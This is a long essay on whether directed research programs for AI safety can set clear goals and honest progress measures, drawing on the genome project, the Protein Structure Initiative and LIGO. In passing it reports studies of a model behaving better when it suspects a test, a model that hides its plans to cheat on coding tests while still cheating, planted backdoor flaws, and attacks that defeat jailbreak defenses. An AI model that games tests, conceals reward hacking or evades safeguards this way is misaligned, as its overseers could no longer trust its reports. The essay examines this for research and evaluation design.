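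The team had a more detailed plan than its slogan suggested. It wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on a huge amount of computing power. To do this, the team planned to find a training method that would keep working when people could no longer judge a model's answers, check the resulting model for problems, and test the whole process on models it had deliberately made misaligned.

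OpenAI proposed something like an acceptance test, in which the team would have to convince the machine-learning and safety communities, with evidence and arguments, that it had solved the problem. This is better than letting the company judge its own work, but OpenAI didn't specify what evidence would be enough. A milestone for July 2025 would have been just as hard to write, because a team can't easily show that it is halfway to convincing people.

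The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike announced in May 2024 that they were leaving, and OpenAI spread the remaining members across its other research groups, a change its leaders described as a way to build safety work into the rest of the company's research. Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* then reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised 20%. Relations among OpenAI's leaders had also broken down. In November 2023 Sutskever had joined other board members in dismissing the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days.

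This case is therefore weak evidence that a broad goal with a deadline must fail. We can learn more from it about obtaining resources than about specifying goals. The team used less than a quarter of its planned time and may have used much less than its promised share of computing power. Even with a narrow goal and a perfect acceptance test, it would have depended on a company that needed the same computers for its products. OpenAI also didn't publish a schedule for providing the computing power, so outsiders couldn't tell in any given month whether the company was behind.

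### Answers that nobody can check

The second proposal, for a training method, is close to something the Superalignment team studied. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied what happens when a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. They used a small model as the supervisor to stand in for people, who may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves.

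The researchers first trained the small model on a task with known answers. They then had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to find out how good it could be. They measured success as the share of the gap that the large model closed:

Gap recovered = (S − W) / (C − W)

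W is the small model's accuracy, S is the accuracy of the large model trained on its answers, and C is the accuracy of the copy of the large model trained on correct answers. If W is 60%, S is 75% and C is 90%, the large model has recovered half the gap between W and C, even though it was trained only on the small model's answers, many of which were wrong.

The team's best method recovered nearly 80% of the performance gap between its smallest and largest models on standard language tasks. Ordinary training recovered only about 10% on predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. A funder could turn this measure into an acceptance test by requiring, say, 90% on twenty tasks the team had never seen.

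The funder would still be testing the method on questions with known answers, when she wants it for questions that nobody can answer. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this problem. A future model may be better at predicting the mistakes people make, and so more likely to copy them. Today's large models have also read a lot of human writing about the tasks in the experiment, which may make it easier for them to find the right answers. The test is still useful, since a method that fails on questions with known answers is unlikely to be safe on the rest. But a passing score can't show that the method will carry over, so the funder also needs a good argument that it will.

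### A planted flaw

The funder can write nearly the whole test for the third proposal in advance. She hires a separate team to plant the listed flaws in some models and leave others clean. One flaw might make a coding model insert a security hole whenever a certain company's name appears. The detector's developers receive the models without labels and submit their findings by an agreed date.

She can also calculate how many models she needs. A detector that caught only 90% of flawed models would catch 29 in a row 4.7% of the time (0.9 multiplied by itself 29 times). So if hers catches all 29, she can be about 95% confident that its true rate is at least 90%. For false alarms, she needs it to pass 59 clean models without a mistake. She would need more of both to allow a few errors. Fine-tuning a hundred small models is well within an FRO's budget.

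A detector that passed the test could still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose one in a hundred models in public use has such a flaw, and someone scans a thousand models. The detector finds nine of the ten flawed models but also flags about fifty clean ones, so only about 15% of its alarms are right. The funder might therefore need a much lower false-alarm rate, depending on whether users will investigate each alarm or just reject the model. Setting that rate is an ordinary engineering decision, much like choosing between one error in 1,000 bases and one in 10,000.

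Choosing the flaws is harder. When NIH checked its pilot laboratories, it drew random samples from the sequences it was going to use, so the samples' error rate was a fair estimate for the rest. The funder can't sample the flaws that future models will develop by themselves. She has to use imitations, and a flaw that an engineer adds in an afternoon of fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than one that emerges over months of training. She can make the test harder by asking several teams to plant flaws in different ways and keeping some of their methods secret. That would show how well the detector handles unfamiliar imitations, but she would still have to guess how closely they resemble flaws that develop without being planted.

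Building a detector of planted flaws is about as clear a goal as sequencing the genome, but it is worth less to the people who want alignment solved. Biologists wanted the sequence itself, whereas hardly anyone wants this detector for its own sake, except perhaps companies worried about sabotage. Each step in narrowing the goal from "solve alignment" to the detector makes the test for success easier to write, but leaves more of the original problem to others.

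### Breaking the problem into parts

One answer is to run many narrow projects that together cover the broad goal. The UK's AI Security Institute has made perhaps the most careful attempt to specify such projects. Its alignment team wrote in a 2025 research agenda that no known technique is reliable for AI more capable than people. The team proposes to start from a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. They write the argument as if they already had all the evidence, look for the steps they can't support, and turn each gap into a question for specialists who may never have worked on alignment.

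Their main example uses debate, a training method in which two copies of a model argue about an answer and a human judge picks the winner. The idea is that a judge who couldn't find a mistake alone may recognize one when an opponent points it out. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues considered an AI system that does safety research inside an AI company. They rested the argument on four claims:

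1. Training has made the system good at debate.
2. A system that is good at debate is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest once it is in use.
4. The company can tolerate some mistakes in the way it uses the system.

Some of these claims are much easier to test than others. Engineers can measure how often a system wins debates. The link between winning and honesty needs theory as well, because a dishonest debater might win with an argument so long and tangled that nobody could find the mistake. In 2025, Geoffrey Irving of the institute, with Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind, designed a new form of debate to address this problem. They proved that an honest debater can win it without far more computing power than a dishonest one, provided that the argument doesn't depend on tiny changes in the debaters' estimates.

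This is much like what the genome planners did. The researchers took a vague worry about dishonest AI, found a step that mathematicians could work on, and got a result that other mathematicians can check. In July 2025 the institute extended the approach with the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million. Its research problems come from fields including cryptography, game theory, learning theory, interpretability and cognitive science. Some are close to a precise mathematical question, while others only describe a direction for experiments. A funder could write an acceptance test for the first kind fairly easily, but would need a research lead to narrow down the second.

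#### Whether the parts add up

Sequencing centers also divided their work, and putting the pieces together was a separate problem. In 1988 the National Research Council worried that repeated stretches of DNA would make it hard to tell which pieces were adjacent, and it wanted the pilot projects partly to test this. But neighboring pieces overlapped, so a laboratory could match them by comparing the letters at their ends, and the maps showed roughly where each piece should go.

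The parts of a safety case have no such overlap. A theorist might prove that honesty is the best strategy in debate for a system that training has made as good as possible at the game. An engineer might then show that a real system wins 95% of its debates. Both results can be correct without supporting each other, because the real system isn't as good as possible and the proof may not apply to it. Somebody has to study how quickly honesty declines as a system falls short of the best possible play, which neither specialist was asked to do.

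Errors can also add up. If the four claims were independent and each were 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four were true would be only 66%. They probably aren't independent, so the exact figure means little, but a funder who saw four successful projects could easily be overconfident.

Even a successful safety case would not solve alignment as a whole. It relies on the claim that the company can tolerate some mistakes, so it doesn't cover uses where a single dishonest answer could be disastrous. The debate sketch also concentrates on honesty, and an honest system could still help a user do something terrible. The institute's researchers present their work as a way of finding gaps and don't claim that the current list is complete. That is sensible for a research agenda, but it would be a weak basis for a contract to solve the whole problem.

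A funder could test how well the parts fit together by paying for the equivalent of the million-base pilots. One team would write a complete safety case for a small open-weight model doing a single job, such as reviewing code, with evidence for every claim and every link between claims. A second team would have a year to make the model do something the safety case had ruled out, with a cash prize for success. If the second team succeeded, both teams could trace which claim had failed, or discover that every claim was true but the safety case had left out one it needed.

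## Whether progress can be counted without the count becoming the aim

A funder can't wait five years to find out whether a program was worth paying for. By the second year she will want to see progress, usually on a proxy measure because the result she wants doesn't exist yet. If she ties funding to that measure, the program will raise it. The Protein Structure Initiative (PSI), which NIH funded from 2000 to 2015, shows how this arrangement can go wrong even when the engineering works and nobody cheats.

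### One structure for each family

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. DNA gives the order of the amino acids but not the shape. To find the shape, researchers usually purify the protein, get it to form a crystal and study how the crystal scatters x-rays. According to Science (2008), Andrzej Joachimiak and six colleagues spent more than two years in the early 1990s on one large protein.

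Genome projects were soon producing sequences much faster than anyone could solve protein structures. In April 1998 scientists met at NIH to plan a response, according to *Protein Structure Initiative Meeting*, published by the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), the part of NIH that paid for the program. Because related proteins fold in similar ways, they hoped a program could sort proteins into families, solve a representative structure for each, and use computers to predict the rest. Biologists call these predictions homology models.

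In the first phase, nine pilot centers spent five years testing whether robots and software could handle every step from gene to structure. In the second phase, which began in 2005, four large centers produced structures in bulk while smaller ones worked on difficult proteins and better methods.

The program needed a way to stop centers from solving near copies of known proteins. A common rule was to call a structure novel if the protein's amino acid sequence was less than 30% identical to that of any protein with a known structure. A stricter test was whether the structure was the first from its protein family.

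### What a structure cost

*The Impact of Structural Genomics* (2006) has the best early figures. It is by Chandonia and Brenner, who both worked at one of the pilot centers. By January 2005 the nine centers had solved 1,032 proteins, 597 of them novel by the 30% rule. About a fifth of the centers' structures were the first from their family, compared with 5% of those from laboratories outside such programs. The paper also compares costs over the whole pilot phase.

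| What one counts | Cost at PSI centers | Estimated cost at other laboratories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any structure | $211,000 | $250,000–300,000 |
| A novel structure (30% rule) | $364,000 | $532,000–1.9 million |
| The first structure from a family | $1.0 million | $1.5–5.5 million |
| A new overall shape or distant group of families | $2.2 million | $2.0–7.3 million |

The right-hand column is rough because it extrapolates from an estimate whose method was unpublished. Some of the centers' collaborators also paid part of the costs themselves. But the centers had bought equipment that would save money later, and in the final year their average cost per structure fell to $138,000.

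The comparison depends on the unit. The centers mostly solved small, single proteins, so over the whole pilot phase they spent 2–32% more per amino acid than other laboratories. A count of structures also gives every structure the same weight. Thomas Steitz's laboratory at Yale solved only 46 in the same five years, while the most productive PSI center solved 224, but one of the 46 was the larger half of the ribosome, which builds proteins in every cell. Steitz later shared a Nobel Prize for that work.

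Chandonia and Brenner also compared citations for 104 structures from centers in PSI and similar programs around the world with citations for 104 structures from other laboratories. The median was 4 citations for the centers' structures and 11.5 for the others. A third of the centers' structures had no published paper, because the centers could solve structures faster than they could write about them.

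### Why an honest center picks easy proteins

Suppose a center has $10 million a year. A small bacterial protein costs $100,000 to solve, and a human protein that sits in a cell membrane costs $1 million. Biologists have asked for eight of the human proteins. The center can solve those eight and 20 bacterial proteins, for a total of 28 structures, or it can solve 100 bacterial proteins and none of the ones the biologists asked for.

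Now the funder sets a target of 80 structures a year. To meet it, the center can take on at most two human proteins. The director may agree with the biologists about which proteins matter, but she has forty staff whose jobs depend on the next renewal.

Counting only novel structures doesn't help much, because the center can look for easy bacterial proteins in unfamiliar families. The funder could instead count each human protein as ten structures, to match its cost. Then every mix scores 100, so the center has no reason to avoid difficult proteins, but also none to choose the eight that biologists need over eight other difficult ones. To fix that, somebody has to judge which proteins are important, which the funder had hoped to avoid by counting.

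### The 2007 assessment

In 2007, NIGMS asked nine outside scientists to assess the program. The resulting *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel* concluded that the program was doing well by its own goals, though its other conclusions were very different. The program had solved about 2,700 structures. By a measure that gives less weight to proteins resembling known ones, 71% of its output was novel, compared with 16% elsewhere. The panel also thought the program's technology was excellent.

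But the panel called the concepts behind the program "seriously flawed". The number of known families kept growing almost in proportion to the number of known sequences, so nobody could finish covering them. One analysis had sorted known proteins into 300,000 groups, about 10,000 of which had a member with a known structure. After seven years, the program had accounted for perhaps 15% of those, or 1,500, which was about half a percent of all the groups.

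The panel also thought that biologists could learn little from most of the structures about what the proteins did. The program measured its success by novel structures, so the panel wasn't surprised that centers hadn't chosen targets for their biological importance. The production line made this worse by favoring proteins that were easy to make and crystallize. The committee that chose targets had no cell biologists or geneticists, and centers had little reason to follow up the few important structures they found.

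Other useful work suffered. The homology models were supposed to make each structure valuable, but the program spent far less on improving them than on solving structures. It was also so late in setting up its shared store of materials that the store had not opened when the panel met, though ordinary bad planning, rather than the count, could explain that delay.

Jeremy Berg, then director of NIGMS, replied that most of the new families were tiny, and that one structure from a large family could help with hundreds of proteins. He also said that 35% of the structures had a function established by experiment, and another 45% had one assigned by computer. The modeler John Moult told Science that improving the accuracy of homology models had never been a stated goal. His point was fair, but it suggests that the program's goals left out something its users needed.

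### Petsko's criticism and the end of the program

Gregory Petsko, a structural biologist at Brandeis University, was harsher in *An idea whose time has gone* (2007). He thought that solving a structure in isolation had no more intellectual content than assembling a car. His best example was the leukemia drug Gleevec. While Novartis was developing it, the only available structure of the target protein showed its open form, but the drug binds to the closed form. A catalog might list that protein as solved and still not help the people designing the drug.

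Petsko also accused the program of loosening its goals for the second phase until it could hardly fail, while the panel thought the main goal was unattainable. Both criticisms can be right, because a center can always add families to its total without getting near the end of the list.

He wanted to spend the program's $60 million a year on 100 to 200 ordinary research grants. Berg told *Science* that the money would return to the institute's general budget, and that the share of that budget going to individual structural biology grants would probably rise only from 6.3% to 6.7%. In a rebuttal, *An idea whose time has come* (2007), European scientists running similar projects proposed adjusting the program to biologists' needs.

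NIGMS did roughly that in 2010, when the program's third phase, PSI:Biology, partnered its centers with biology laboratories to work on proteins those laboratories cared about. Three years later NIGMS announced it would end the program in 2015. According to Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax*, NIGMS's advisers thought PSI had succeeded but run its course. NIH's budget had also shrunk, and it was rejecting more than 80% of grant applications. Steven Almo, who led one of the centers, complained that the new phase was just becoming productive. The closure therefore doesn't show that the count ruined the program, though a program with more grateful users might have survived the cuts.

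### What the program deserves credit for

Even the critics on the panel praised the program's methods. Crystallographers outside the program now use automated x-ray facilities and software that it helped develop. Its supporters told *Science* that the cost per structure had fallen from $250,000 in 2000 to $66,000 in 2008. The panel put the cost at nearly $100,000, and the two sides probably included different program expenses.

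The stronger defense of the program came in 2020, when AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. AlphaFold had learned from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive where the program and other researchers deposited structures. It in effect achieved the program's long-range goal, which NIGMS (2007) described as making the structures of most proteins easily obtainable from their DNA sequences.

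Standley, Nakanishi and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of structural genomics*, argue that critics judged structural genomics programs too soon. They describe Japan's Protein 3000 project, which promised 3,000 structures in five years, delivered 3,199 and still drew criticism for its cost. One of them had worked on the project's data, so they are not neutral, but AlphaFold did need the archive of protein structures.

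PSI's share of the credit is harder to estimate. Grabowski, Niedzialkowska and colleagues count about 13,500 structures from all such programs worldwide between 2000 and 2015. The archive held roughly 170,000 when DeepMind trained AlphaFold, so the programs together supplied about 8%, and PSI only part of that. But the programs' structures were unusually varied. In *Structural Genomics’ Role in Innovative Structure Characterization*, Chandonia and Brenner (2023) report that at their peak, from 2003 to 2007, the programs produced about half of all the first structures solved for a protein family. They argue that deep learning needed this variety.

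Some evidence counts against them. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, rebuilt the successful 2020 version of AlphaFold and trained it on much smaller and less varied sets of proteins. It still predicted unfamiliar shapes surprisingly well. AlphaFold also depended on millions of sequences from genome projects, and on the Human Genome Project's practice of sharing data quickly. So PSI probably helped, but AlphaFold might well have succeeded without it.

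Nobody could have used AlphaFold to defend the program in 2007, because it didn't exist yet. The number of novel structures was a poor measure of what biologists could use at the time, though perhaps a better measure of what would later help train such software.

### Three numbers a safety program might promise

A directed AI safety program would probably give its funder a benchmark score, the number of evaluations completed or the number of failures fixed as evidence of progress. All three are easy to report every quarter.

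#### Benchmark scores

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined each of dozens of models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one score for general capability, then checked how closely safety benchmarks correlated with that score. Many correlated closely, including TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. A program that had promised a higher TruthfulQA score could have met its target just by waiting for a company to release a bigger model.

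The problem didn't affect every benchmark. More capable models did worse on a test that counted knowledge of dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, as a risk, because they had more of that knowledge. Several of the same researchers then helped build MASK, a better test of honesty released in 2025. It uses a neutral question to find out what a model believes, then pressures the model to say something else, for example by having it write publicity for a company with an embarrassing secret. A model loses points for contradicting its own belief, but not for being wrong. Larger models had more factual knowledge but did not score higher for honesty.

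A funder can apply the same idea to other benchmarks by paying only for improvement beyond what general capability predicts. Suppose a program's model scored 65 last year and its new model scores 80, but other models as capable as the new one score 78 on average. The program should get credit for 2 points instead of 15.

A test result can also mislead if the model recognizes the test. Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules secretly or hide information from its users (*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, 2025). The rate of such behavior in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested, and the researchers found that this belief made it behave better. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use, and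 they couldn't tell how much.

#### Evaluations completed

A program could promise 200 evaluations a year, most of which would cost far less than one good evaluation. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Such tests matter because a model that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly could easily have a true rate anywhere from about 72% to 88%. Two hundred evaluations of this size may not show which of two similar models is safer.

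An evaluation's scoring rule can also be faulty. Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined a popular test in which models act as customer-service agents. In some of its airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible and the right response is to change nothing. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks. This test measures capability, but safety tests can have the same flaw, since a model that refuses every request gets a perfect score for refusing dangerous ones.

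#### Failures fixed

The number of failures fixed depends on who is looking for them, even if it sounds closer to the real aim. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defenses against attempts to trick language models into ignoring their safeguards or their users' instructions. Most of the defenses had originally blocked nearly every attack, but the new attacks the team designed for each defense got past most of the twelve more than 90% of the time. The original developers had fixed the failures they tested for, but attackers can change their methods.

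Training against a failure can hide it. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught much of this cheating by reading the first model's reasoning, which often included a plan to cheat. When the researchers penalized the first model for writing such plans, it wrote fewer of them but went on cheating, so counting detected plans would have overstated progress.

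### Ways to keep the count honest

Letting users choose the targets is the most direct remedy, but they need to choose more than a small share of them. During PSI's second phase, the large centers had to spend 15% of their effort on proteins that other researchers nominated and another 15% on medically relevant ones. The panel still found that few of the structures mattered to biologists. A safety program could let outside evaluators choose half of its tests and have them confirm that they used the results.

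Users tend to ask for what they need now, and no biologist would have asked for the obscure protein of unknown function that Standley and colleagues describe. Its structure came out of Protein 3000, and its resemblance to part of a human protein helped researchers discover that the human one controls inflammation by breaking down RNA. By 2023, according to Chandonia and Brenner, scientists were solving only about 20 first structures from protein families each month, less than half the peak rate. AI safety has the further problem that some users are companies that might prefer tests their models can pass.

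Held-out tests are harder to game. Every two years since 1994, protein modelers have competed to predict structures that laboratories have just solved but not yet released. Few of the first models were any good, but by 2006 about 80% were close enough to add useful information, Science reported. PSI supplied most of the structures for these contests, which may have been among its most valuable contributions. The right answers came from measuring real proteins, but a safety program has to keep inventing new hidden tests, because developers can train on old ones once they leak. It also has to pay a separate team of attackers to look for failures that its own staff didn't imagine. That team could easily cost a fifth of the budget, and the failures it found would make the program's numbers look worse.

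Outside review can catch a bad measure, but it may come too late. By the time the panel reported, NIH had spent more than $500 million. In NIGMS's *Recommendations for the Future of the PSI* (2009), the program's own advisers still called its capacity to solve structures "truly stunning". A safety program should have its first outside review within two years. The reviewers could ask ten people outside the program what they had done with its results. In a field this small, though, many qualified reviewers would be friends or rivals of the people they were judging. Asking about use could also undervalue a dataset that has few users at first but becomes valuable much later.

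## Whether a few scientists can direct many engineers

LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves, nearly collapsed before construction began, even though it had a clear goal and an exact measure of progress. Its founders were outstanding physicists who had never run anything so large. A safety program led by a few good researchers could have the same problem.

A gravitational wave stretches space in one direction while squeezing it in another. Each LIGO observatory splits a laser beam, sends the two halves down four-kilometer arms at right angles, and compares the lengths of the arms when the light returns. The first detectors were designed to detect a change of about one part in 10²¹, which over four kilometers is roughly a four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

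### Three leaders and no director

In 1976 Kip Thorne, a theorist at Caltech, persuaded the institute to start experimental work on gravitational waves. A committee chose Ronald Drever of Glasgow to lead it. Drever was known for doing difficult experiments with very little. In the *Ronald W. P. Drever Oral History Interview* (Cohen 1997), he describes using borrowed equipment and car batteries at his parents' house to test whether inertia is the same in every direction. The committee also considered Rainer Weiss of MIT but worried that he had too many other interests.

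Nobody asked whether Drever would work well in a large group. Thomas Tombrello, who served on the committee, explains in *Thomas A. Tombrello Oral History Interview on LIGO* (Cohen, 1998) that they were hiring for small-group physics and needed someone inventive.

Drever built a prototype with 40-meter arms at Caltech, while Weiss's group at MIT worked with industry to study whether a much longer detector was feasible. NSF would not support two competing projects, so the groups had to combine. Drever, Thorne and Weiss ran the combined project together and became known as the troika.

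Drever and Weiss disagreed about the basic design. Weiss wanted the light to bounce back and forth between separate spots on the mirrors, and Drever wanted it to build up along a single path between them. Drever also wanted to build a medium-sized detector next, but Thorne told him nobody would fund it. The optics and the budget depended on these choices, so engineers couldn't get far until someone made them. In 1986 an outside committee recommended going ahead with LIGO but urged the project to appoint a single director, as Weiss recalls in an essay for the Shaw Prize.

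### Vogt's directorship

Tombrello was in charge of finding a director for LIGO. He thought of Rochus Vogt, Caltech's provost, although the two men had been enemies. Vogt took over in 1987. He chose Drever's optical design, which annoyed Weiss, and got both groups behind a proposal that went to NSF in 1989. Then he lobbied for it in Washington, although very few scientists worked on gravitational waves and some influential physicists opposed the project. Congress approved LIGO in 1992. Tombrello told Cohen that no one else could have united the groups and got the money.

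By then, however, the project was failing. Tombrello thinks this was because Vogt had built a tribe by telling a small team that everyone else was against them. This motivated them well until the team had to grow and its members saw each newcomer as an outsider. Tombrello had recommended an oversight committee in 1987, but Vogt didn't want one, and Caltech set one up only around the end of 1992. When the committee asked Vogt about his biggest problem, he complained that NSF was paying too slowly, but the balance sheet showed about $20 million that he hadn't spent. Tombrello thought he didn't have enough people to spend it.

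LIGO did badly in a technical review in the summer of 1992 and a management review the following spring. Barry Barish, a Caltech particle physicist who saw the technical review as a member of the oversight committee, says in *Barry C. Barish Oral History Interview* (Cohen, 1998) that both were far harsher than any he had seen. NSF held back the construction money. After a tense meeting at NSF in January 1994, Caltech replaced Vogt as director.

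Barish and Tombrello disagree about the quality of the work Vogt left behind. Barish complained that the design had not advanced since 1989, while Tombrello called the team's prototypes superb and its technical decisions brilliant. They may have been judging different parts, since Barish criticized the lasers and the control electronics but never worried about the buildings or the vacuum system.

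### Two accounts of Drever's removal

Drever lost his place on LIGO in July 1992, while Vogt was still director. Drever told Cohen that Vogt had insisted on handling all discussions with NSF, attacked him at weekly meetings and forbidden him to give talks about the project. Drever was removed after he gave a talk in Argentina, apparently with his division head's approval. Several prominent physicists and astronomers supported him. In October Caltech's committee on academic freedom reported in his favor, but the administration did nothing.

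Tombrello thought the committee had been careless. Drever had given it memos that looked damning for Vogt and Caltech's administrators, but Tombrello told Cohen that Drever had left out other memos written in between. The committee hadn't checked whether any were missing. Tombrello isn't a neutral witness, because he had proposed Vogt for the job, but he had also concluded that Vogt had to go. In May 1994 the academic freedom committee proposed that Drever either rejoin LIGO as an ordinary member or have his own laboratory, with $1 million to start it. He chose the laboratory.

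People on both sides thought highly of Drever's science. Gary Sanders, who became LIGO's project manager in 1994, says in *Gary H. Sanders Oral History Interview* (Cohen 1998) that Drever had probably contributed more of the techniques LIGO was using than anyone else. But Sanders thought him unsuited to a large project, because at some point people have to stop improving a design and build it. One of Drever's former students told Tombrello that his thesis topic had changed every morning. This helps explain why Vogt wanted someone else to manage the work, but it doesn't show that Vogt was right to stop Drever from giving talks.

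Tombrello compared Drever with Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist on the Manhattan Project. Neddermeyer wanted to set off a bomb by squeezing its core with explosives, and Robert Oppenheimer gave him a small group to work on the idea before anyone knew whether they would need it. When this method turned out to be the only way to use plutonium, Oppenheimer put the chemist George Kistiakowsky in charge and made Neddermeyer his senior adviser. Neddermeyer wasn't happy, but the project kept both his idea and his advice.

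### What Barish changed

Barish was available because Congress had just canceled the Superconducting Super Collider, an accelerator for which he had been designing a detector. He asked for a month to investigate LIGO before deciding. The team gave him the 1989 proposal to read, but most of the information about what had happened since was in private filing cabinets or people's heads. He had hoped to convince himself that LIGO would work, but he told Cohen that he took the job because he couldn't prove it wouldn't.

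Barish brought in Sanders, who had worked with him on the Super Collider, and they redid the cost estimate, the schedule and parts of the design. He asked for four years to build LIGO and another two and a half to make it work. He also wanted about $15 million for more and better staff. The new budget was about 40% higher than earlier proposals. NSF's governing board considered the plan in November 1994, and LIGO went ahead.

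Barish organized construction as if he were building a bridge. Each person had one boss, a well-defined job, a budget and a delivery date. He didn't think anyone could do research this way, so he set up a second organization, the LIGO Laboratory, while construction was still under way. Some people worked for both. In 1998 construction cost about $80 million and the Laboratory about $8 million.

Barish expected the Laboratory to have about 120 staff by 2000. Around 50 would be physicists, from students to professors, 50 would be engineers and other technical staff, and 20 would be support staff. LIGO therefore planned for about one physicist per engineer or other technical employee once it was doing research, whereas a funder hoping that three scientists can direct thirty engineers is counting on one scientist for every ten.

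The LIGO Scientific Collaboration started in 1997 for scientists outside the Laboratory, which Caltech and MIT ran. Barish thought good outside scientists wouldn't join unless they had the same opportunities as people at those two institutions, so the Collaboration had its own rules and elected officers, somewhat like the big experiments at CERN. It had nearly twenty institutions and about two hundred scientists by 1998, and Drever also joined. Every six months, the Collaboration compared each group's results with the specific work it had promised to do.

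Barish's reorganization saved LIGO but did not make its schedule reliable. He told Cohen in 1998 that he was still "very much scared" of the years after construction. He was aiming for a working detector in 2002, but LIGO reached its design sensitivity only in 2005 and detected its first gravitational wave in 2015, with upgraded equipment.

Later accounts from LIGO emphasize finding the right leader for each stage. Slides about what brain researchers could learn from the project (LIGO, 2016) credit the founders with realizing that they lacked the management, engineering and communication skills to lead it. Tombrello similarly thought Drever had the ideas, Vogt could get the money and Barish could build the detector. Dietrich's *Realizing LIGO* includes a description of the project as an important case study of a field moving from small science to big science.

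The sociologist Harry Collins, who spent decades studying gravitational-wave researchers, is more cautious. His *Growing Pains* examines how LIGO's organization changed along with its science and politics, but he doesn't think anyone can explain its upheavals without considering the people involved. He also left open how far the science had been ready for such routine management. The 2015 detection shows that routine didn't prevent success, but not whether a looser organization would have succeeded sooner or whether Barish's methods would have worked as well at an earlier stage.

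### The methods of project management

Most of the methods Barish and Sanders brought to LIGO were standard practice in large engineering projects. The table explains the main ones, using an imaginary safety program that has promised ten test environments for AI models.

| Method | What it means | In the safety program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Work breakdown | Dividing the deliverable into parts until each has one owner | One engineer owns the sandbox, another the transcript store, another the graders |
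| Cost and schedule baseline | An agreed estimate of what each part will cost and when it will be ready | Ten environments at $200,000 each, one a month |
| Change control | A rule about who may change the plan, and what they must check first | Nobody changes the transcript format until the grading team has estimated the cost |
| Contingency | Money or time held back for problems | $400,000 that only the project manager can release |
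| Interface definition | A written agreement about what each part supplies to the others | A list of everything a transcript must contain |

A baseline lets a manager find trouble early. Suppose the program has finished four environments after five months and spent $1 million. The plan called for five environments by then and budgeted $800,000 for the first four, so each dollar is buying 80 cents' worth of planned work. If this continues, ten environments will cost $2 million divided by 0.8, or $2.5 million. The project manager can see halfway through the program that the contingency won't cover the difference.

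The calculation assumes that completed work remains usable. If the newest models can tell that all four environments are tests, the program may have to rebuild them, and its real progress is close to zero, which an accountant can't discover from the spending figures.

LIGO's lasers show why change control matters. The 1989 design used a gas laser that produced green light. Barish thought solid-state lasers were clearly better in the long run, but they produced infrared light, and the mirrors were coated for a particular color. Changing the laser meant changing the optics too, so an engineer who looked only at the laser would have badly underestimated the cost.

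A strict rule could also have stopped the change. Barish told Cohen that in most experiments people freeze the design before building it, but LIGO had to keep evolving because nobody yet knew how to build a good enough detector. In CERN Courier's *Success in scientific management* (2020), he argues that neither a textbook hierarchy nor an ordinary physics group can build such an instrument. LIGO needed enough discipline to finish things on time and enough freedom to improve them. The hard part, he adds, was winning over researchers who dislike any structure.

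### Pairs of people and pairs of parts

Managers need well-defined interfaces because the number of possible conversations grows much faster than the team. In a team of n people, each can talk to n − 1 others. Multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of pairs is:

n(n − 1) / 2

A research lead and her three colleagues form six pairs of people who might need to talk to each other. A team of ten has 45 such pairs, and a team of thirty has 435. If every change might matter to everyone, a team of thirty can easily spend most of its week in meetings.

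Suppose the lead divides the thirty into five groups of six. Each group has 15 pairs, which makes 75. If one person from each group handles its dealings with the other groups, that adds ten pairs, for a total of 85. The reduction is large, but it depends on the groups rarely needing to know the details of each other's work.

LIGO's control system was hard to divide in this way. The mirrors hung from wires so they could move freely, and sensors and small magnets kept correcting their positions. Barish described fifteen or twenty adjustments that could affect one another. Twenty adjustments make 190 pairs, and no one could fully calculate how each pair would interact.

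The older electronics had many of these relationships built into their circuits, and the engineer who designed much of the system kept his documents in his own cabinet. Barish compared this to an accelerator he had worked on as a student, where one operator knew which knob to turn after turning another but couldn't write it down. He had LIGO use digital circuits wherever it still could, so that people could change the relationships in software as they learned more. He expected the resulting mix of older and digital circuits to cause years of trouble.

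### The Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider, an accelerator planned for an 87-kilometer tunnel in Texas, had far more managers than LIGO, but Congress still canceled it in October 1993. Its estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $10 billion, partly because physicists decided that the magnets needed a wider opening for the beam. The government had already spent about $2 billion on the project.

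People disagreed about management well before then. Congress's auditors reported early in 1993 that the project was over budget and behind schedule, and that it still didn't have a fully working system for tracking either. The laboratory's defenders blamed Congress, which provided less money per year than the schedule required, and the Department of Energy, whose officials supervised the laboratory closely. Delays add to costs because a laboratory has to pay its staff while they wait, so both sides could be right about the same overrun.

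Better accounting might not have saved the Super Collider. The Cold War was over, Congress wanted to reduce the deficit, and other countries had contributed much less than the project's supporters hoped. Sanders told Cohen that the laboratory, the department and Congress all had other agendas, while Caltech and NSF agreed that they wanted LIGO to work. He resolved never again to join an experiment that was likely to lose support before it was finished.

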